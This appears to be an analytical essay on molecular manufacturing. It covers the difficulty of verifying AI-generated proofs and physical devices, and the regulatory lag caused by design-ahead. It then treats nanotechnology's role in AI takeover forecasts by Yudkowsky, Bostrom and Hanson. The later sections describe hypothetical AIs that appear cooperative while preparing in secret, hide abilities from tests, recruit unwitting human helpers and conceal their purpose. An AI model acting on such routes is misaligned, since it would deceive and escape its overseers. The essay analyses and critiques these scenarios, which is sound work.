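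Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the Lean code needs five and so proves a weaker statement. In another, both the result and the argument differ. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code reflects a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

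The release is also a test of Drexler's expectation that people will ask for work they can check. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found one of the papers so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. OpenAI could presumably have spent more effort on readability, since it had people edit one important paper for that purpose, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. But it published hundreds of others before most had Lean proofs. This suggests that checkable work won't appear automatically, even in a field where computers can check it. Buyers of molecular machines might be more demanding, because they would have more to lose from a mistake.

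### Why a physical device is harder to check

A computer can check a proof completely because a proof consists only of its steps. A computer could also check a proof that a design for a molecular machine meets its specification, but that proof would hold only within a mathematical model of chemistry. If the model gets one energy margin wrong, the machine could fail even if the proof has no errors.

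The finished object may also differ from the design, because molecular tools sometimes misplace atoms and a nanofactory would have to leave most placements unchecked. Copying a computer file, by comparison, normally produces an identical file.

It is also hard to write down everything a device must not do. A theorem may take a few lines to state, but a statement that a device is safe must cover every person, material and other machine it might come into contact with. The makers of thalidomide had not tested its effects on unborn children when it went on sale as a sedative in 1957. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children before companies withdrew it.

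People rely on testing for many things they don't understand. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked. Tests could be more informative for molecular machines, because a factory could make many identical copies. If a device passes n tests without failing, its failure rate is probably below 3/n, so showing a rate below one in 10¹⁵ takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ tests. A trillion devices, each working a million times a second, would finish them in three milliseconds, though someone would need a way to detect a single failure.

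Testing is much less useful for finding a deliberately hidden fault. Suppose a device misbehaves only when it receives one particular 128-bit signal. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible signals, and the same trillion devices would need about ten trillion years to try them all. An inspector who could read the design might find the trigger in an afternoon. Understanding the design therefore matters most when people have reason to distrust the designer, the worry Vinge raised about helpful advice.

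### Designing products before the tools exist

Institutions could fall behind even if every device were easy to understand, because much of the design work can be done before the devices can be built. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler expected engineers to use computer models to design products for assemblers before the first assembler existed, which he called "design-ahead". Chip companies do something similar when they design a processor for a manufacturing process that isn't ready yet.

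If engineers start designing a product L years before the first factory starts working, and the design takes d years, the product will be ready d − L years after the factory starts working. If L is larger than d, it will be ready as soon as the factory starts working.

| Time needed to design the product | Wait with no early start | Wait with a 5-year start | Wait with a 10-year start |
|---|---|---|---|
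| 2 years | 2 years | none | none |
| 5 years | 5 years | none | none |
| 10 years | 10 years | 5 years | none |
| 15 years | 15 years | 10 years | 5 years |

Without early design, these four products would appear over 13 years, and regulators could learn from the first before the next arrived. With a ten-year start on design, three of them would appear on the same day, when the first factory was completed and the stockpiled designs could be built.

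Regulators usually work far more slowly than that. The European Commission proposed REACH, the European Union's main law on chemicals, in October 2003. It took effect in June 2007, and companies had until 2018 to register the last existing substances. Phoenix estimated that growing a full nanofactory from one working fabricator would take at least 40 days. The US Food and Drug Administration has recently approved about 50 new drugs a year, and at that rate an agency would need about 20 years to approve a thousand new designs.

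The release would probably be less sudden than the table implies, because some designs would rest on wrong calculations and need testing and correction. A factory that could make a new prototype within hours would speed this up, but safety tests that require watching people or ecosystems for years would take as long as they do now.

Early design also gives regulators time to prepare. If engineers spent ten years publishing designs for products they couldn't yet make, officials could study the designs and write rules in the meantime. They would lose most of this advantage if an AI privately produced all the designs within days. The main warning would then come from the slower physical work of building the first factory, and only if outsiders could see it.

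Governments could also make rules that don't depend on predicting the products. They could require every nanofactory to be built to make only designs that an inspector had approved, much as Freitas assumed that home factories would be unable to copy themselves. A slow agency would then delay useful products instead of letting dangerous ones through. The rule would have to be in place before the first factory ran, and it would not restrict a factory that an AI had built for itself.

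## How the argument is used in forecasts of AI takeover and strategic advantage

An AI trying to build its own factory would begin with almost no physical power. It would run on computers that people own, power and repair, and it could affect the world mainly by sending messages. Anyone who forecasts that AI will take control from humanity has to explain how it would get from there to an industry of its own. Molecular manufacturing is one of the oldest explanations. It would let the AI start very small, because the machines could copy themselves.

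### The scenario from 2008 to 2025

In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) said such an AI would want "rapid infrastructure", a way to affect the physical world quickly and on a large scale. In his example, the AI gets people to carry out a few laboratory steps without knowing their purpose, and these produce crude molecular machines that build better ones. He imagined this taking about a week, or more than 19,000 years of thinking time for an AI that ran a million times faster than a person.

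He chose molecular manufacturing because its basic operations are fast and because atoms are a ready supply of identical parts. He admitted that he had made the scenario up, and expected an AI to try another path if one was blocked. He also advised engineers to assume that an AI would have absolute power, since a design that would hurt people under that assumption is a bad design even if the AI never gets that power. The assumption is sensible for testing a design, but it isn't evidence that an AI could get such power.

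The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. In the four phases of his takeover scenario, people build an AI that can improve itself, it becomes superintelligent, it prepares in secret while appearing cooperative, and it acts openly once nobody can stop it. Bostrom included Yudkowsky's example to illustrate how an AI could gain physical power.

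In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky used nanotechnology to show how an AI could overpower people without relying on human industry, and how capable a helpful AI would have to be. He expected that five other developers would be able to build an AI capable of destroying the world two years after the first could. The first developer would therefore need its AI to perform a "pivotal act" that stopped the others. His example was using nanotechnology to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI. He didn't recommend doing this, and he called it a mild exaggeration of the capability needed.

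He argued that an AI that could do this could also build nanotechnology, so developers could not rely on it being too weak to be dangerous. They also could not train it through a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, because each attempt would cost too much. Its good behaviour would have to carry over from easier and safer tasks.

Nanotechnology plays a smaller part in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It*. They discuss it mainly in the online supplement, where they describe tiny factories that double in number every hour and join to form structures as large as power plants. They write that an AI only months ahead of its rivals could use these factories to eliminate all competition, and they call the technology "a permanent and decisive strategic advantage". But they say this guess isn't critical to their argument, and the book's takeover story doesn't involve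 atomically precise manufacturing.

### Tiny quantities and human helpers

Critics of these scenarios point out that a laboratory would supply far too little material to threaten an army. Defenders reply that the starting amount hardly matters if the machines can double their number repeatedly. Starting with a thousandth as much material adds only ten doublings, which take ten hours if the machines double every hour.

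The reply works only once a machine exists that can copy itself from materials it can find. Until then, the AI would have to place more orders and involve more people to make more devices. The first products would probably be soft and protein-like, and nobody has demonstrated the later generations of devices that would lead from these to hard machines. The AI would also have to work out why each failed attempt went wrong, using whatever its helpers could measure.

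If the work took more than a few orders, it would need buildings, equipment, staff and perhaps permits. These take weeks or months to arrange, and each new person might become suspicious. Suppose each helper independently has a 2 percent chance of noticing something wrong and reporting it. The chance that the project stays secret is then 82 percent with ten helpers and 13 percent with a hundred.

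An AI could reduce this risk by working openly. Contractors often make one part of a product without knowing what the whole is for, and a company that used AI to develop molecular tools would attract investors before it aroused suspicion. The AI would then need to hide only its purpose. This plan seems plausible because such arrangements are ordinary, but it would also limit the AI to the speed of an ordinary laboratory, so the week in Yudkowsky's example would become months or years.

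### A story with many steps

A takeover plan with many steps can easily fail even if each step is likely to work, just as a long sequence of untested devices can. In *For FAI*, a 2013 discussion on an online forum, a contributor with some training in materials science called nanotechnology a "burdensome detail" in warnings about AI. An AI takeover that uses nanotechnology can't be more probable than AI takeover in general, though the added detail may make it sound more convincing. The contributor already believed that an AI could take control by manipulating people and rigging elections, and worried that talk of nanotechnology would put physicists off.

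Another participant replied that nanotechnology was only one of about a dozen technologies an AI might use, and only one had to work. As with Drexler's alternative designs for each part of a machine, having more options helps only if they don't share a weak point. If every technology required months of unnoticed laboratory work, and an AI had only a 30 percent chance of managing that, its overall chance of success couldn't exceed 30 percent, however many technologies it could try.

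Yudkowsky calls the nanotechnology scenario in *AGI Ruin* a "lower-bound model". He expects a superintelligence to find something at least as effective, and uses nanotechnology as his example because people have analysed it in detail. But the analysis he relies on, mainly Drexler's, gives a lower bound on what physics allows, not on what an AI could build in a few weeks starting from a server and an internet connection.

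Nanotechnology is the route to AI takeover that Yudkowsky and others have worked out most fully, so showing that it would fail would weaken his case and give some reason to doubt the vaguer routes. It would not refute his case, because an AI that already had people, money and robots working for it might not need a new technology.

### Whether weaker AIs would matter first

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin* by another AI alignment researcher, accepts that powerful AI could permanently take control from humanity, perhaps in something like a sudden coup. It disagrees about what happens earlier, arguing that by the time an AI can easily overpower people with nanotechnology, other AIs will either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have greatly advanced human research.

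One reason to expect earlier signs is that training repeatedly adjusts a system towards whatever scores well, so it works against an AI that hides its abilities by performing poorly. People should therefore see AIs produce slightly less impressive inventions before any AI could develop molecular manufacturing. This argument is convincing for abilities that developers test. An AI could still do well on every test and hide an ability that nobody had asked it to use, though weaker systems would have given people some idea of what to expect.

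The researcher also disputes Yudkowsky's point about training, arguing that an AI wouldn't have to practise building nanotechnology a million times because it could learn smaller tasks that give quick results. It could then combine those skills in a large project that employed many people at first and fewer later. Outsiders would have more chances to notice and respond to such a project than to a week of secret laboratory work.

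One researcher expects the world to become unrecognisable within years, and possibly months, of feeling a large impact from AI. If an AI took power during that time through robots or control of important institutions, molecular manufacturing would affect what it did afterwards but not whether it won.

### When people hold the first factory

A government or company could seek the same advantage, with or without a superintelligence. Bostrom (2009) wrote that molecular nanotechnology might enable weapons far more destructive than nuclear bombs or biological agents. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies among the challenges that very fast technological progress could bring.

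Suppose two countries start with equally large factories that double every T, but one starts earlier by a time L. While both keep growing, the leader's capacity exceeds the follower's by a factor of

2^(L/T)

| Doubling time | 1-month lead | 6-month lead | 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 billion | growth has already hit its limits | growth has already hit its limits |
| 1 month | 2 | 64 | 17 million |
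| 1 year | 1.06 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 5 years | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.3 |

Yudkowsky expects a two-year gap between AI developers. That lead would be overwhelming if factories doubled every month, but a rival could survive it if factories doubled every five years. Bostrom made a similar point about AI itself in *Superintelligence*. If an AI went from human level to superintelligence within weeks, its developers would probably have no close rival, but if the change took decades, several projects would have time to compete.

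Doubling alone can't make a lead permanent. A kilogram of machinery that doubled every day would outweigh the Earth after 83 days, so growth would have to slow long before then. Rivals would then start to catch up. To stay ahead, the leader would have to use its temporary advantage to claim the best land and resources, or to stop rivals from building factories.

Other states might not wait for that. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* points out that a developer with enough power to enforce a limit on computers could also impose a new world order. Governments would correctly see that power as a threat to their existence. The post argues that Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly they would respond and how hard a secret takeover would be.

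### Hanson's case for trade and imitation

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over a closely related question on their blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to use each of its tools to improve the others, keep the best ones to itself, and emerge with costs so low that it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

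Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents in 1968, decades before most people used them. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few great insights are rarely enough, because useful tools also depend on thousands of small improvements made by a large community of builders and users.

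He then listed conditions that affect how far a winner gets ahead. Leads grow when earlier wins make later ones easier, or when the first competitor can seize and defend something valuable with little effort. They shrink when competitors can copy one another, share technical standards, or buy parts from each other, since a successful company then enriches its suppliers. Hanson thought early life had eliminated all its rivals, but that the gains from farming and industry had spread much more widely, mainly because information leaked more easily.

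Yudkowsky agreed with the conditions on the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity and the advantage of earlier wins explained why human brains had taken over the world while Engelbart had not. He also argued that AI projects with different values would be less likely to cooperate than Engelbart was to share the mouse with fellow scientists. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams building tools.

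A nanofactory would score very highly on recursivity, because it could make another nanofactory. How much it would trade is less clear. Hanson followed Yudkowsky's chapter "Total Nano Domination" with one called "Dreams of Autarky", which means economic self-sufficiency. Phoenix's factory would need outside supplies of feedstock, power and cooling, so its owner would have to pay suppliers, who would share in the gains. The machines that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would need only sunlight and air, so they would have no suppliers. Hanson's expectation therefore fits the first factories that engineers have described much better than the self-sufficient machines in the takeover scenarios.

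### Doubling time, secrecy and half-finished machines

The two sides would probably disagree much less if they agreed on how long a complete production system takes to double. Even if the molecular machines can be copied every hour, the system can't double that fast if a new factory also needs pumps, computers and power lines that take a year to make. The slowest necessary part would then determine the doubling time, and the table's last two rows would be a better guide than its first.

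Secrecy could fail more suddenly with self-copying machines than with other technology. Someone who steals one machine from a chip plant still needs the rest of the plant and people who know how to run it, but by Phoenix's estimate, a thief with one of his fabricators and the 100-gigabyte file describing his factory could grow a full factory in as little as 40 days. One leak could reduce a lead of years to a few weeks. An AI that kept its designs to itself would be harder to steal from than a company with hundreds of employees, but it would still have to guard every working machine.

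Much also depends on whether developers can earn money before the technology is complete. Designed proteins already have medical uses, and the 2007 roadmap proposed making sensors and quantum devices with early molecular tools. Developers who sell such products have to show customers what they can do, and competitors can then hire their staff, read their patents and copy their methods. CBN Nano Technologies, which is still far from having a factory, has published its recipes for tool molecules. Hanson would expect the technology to spread this way. If only a complete fabricator were useful, rivals would have much less to copy and less reason to invest, and the first group to finish could get far ahead before anyone else had seriously started.
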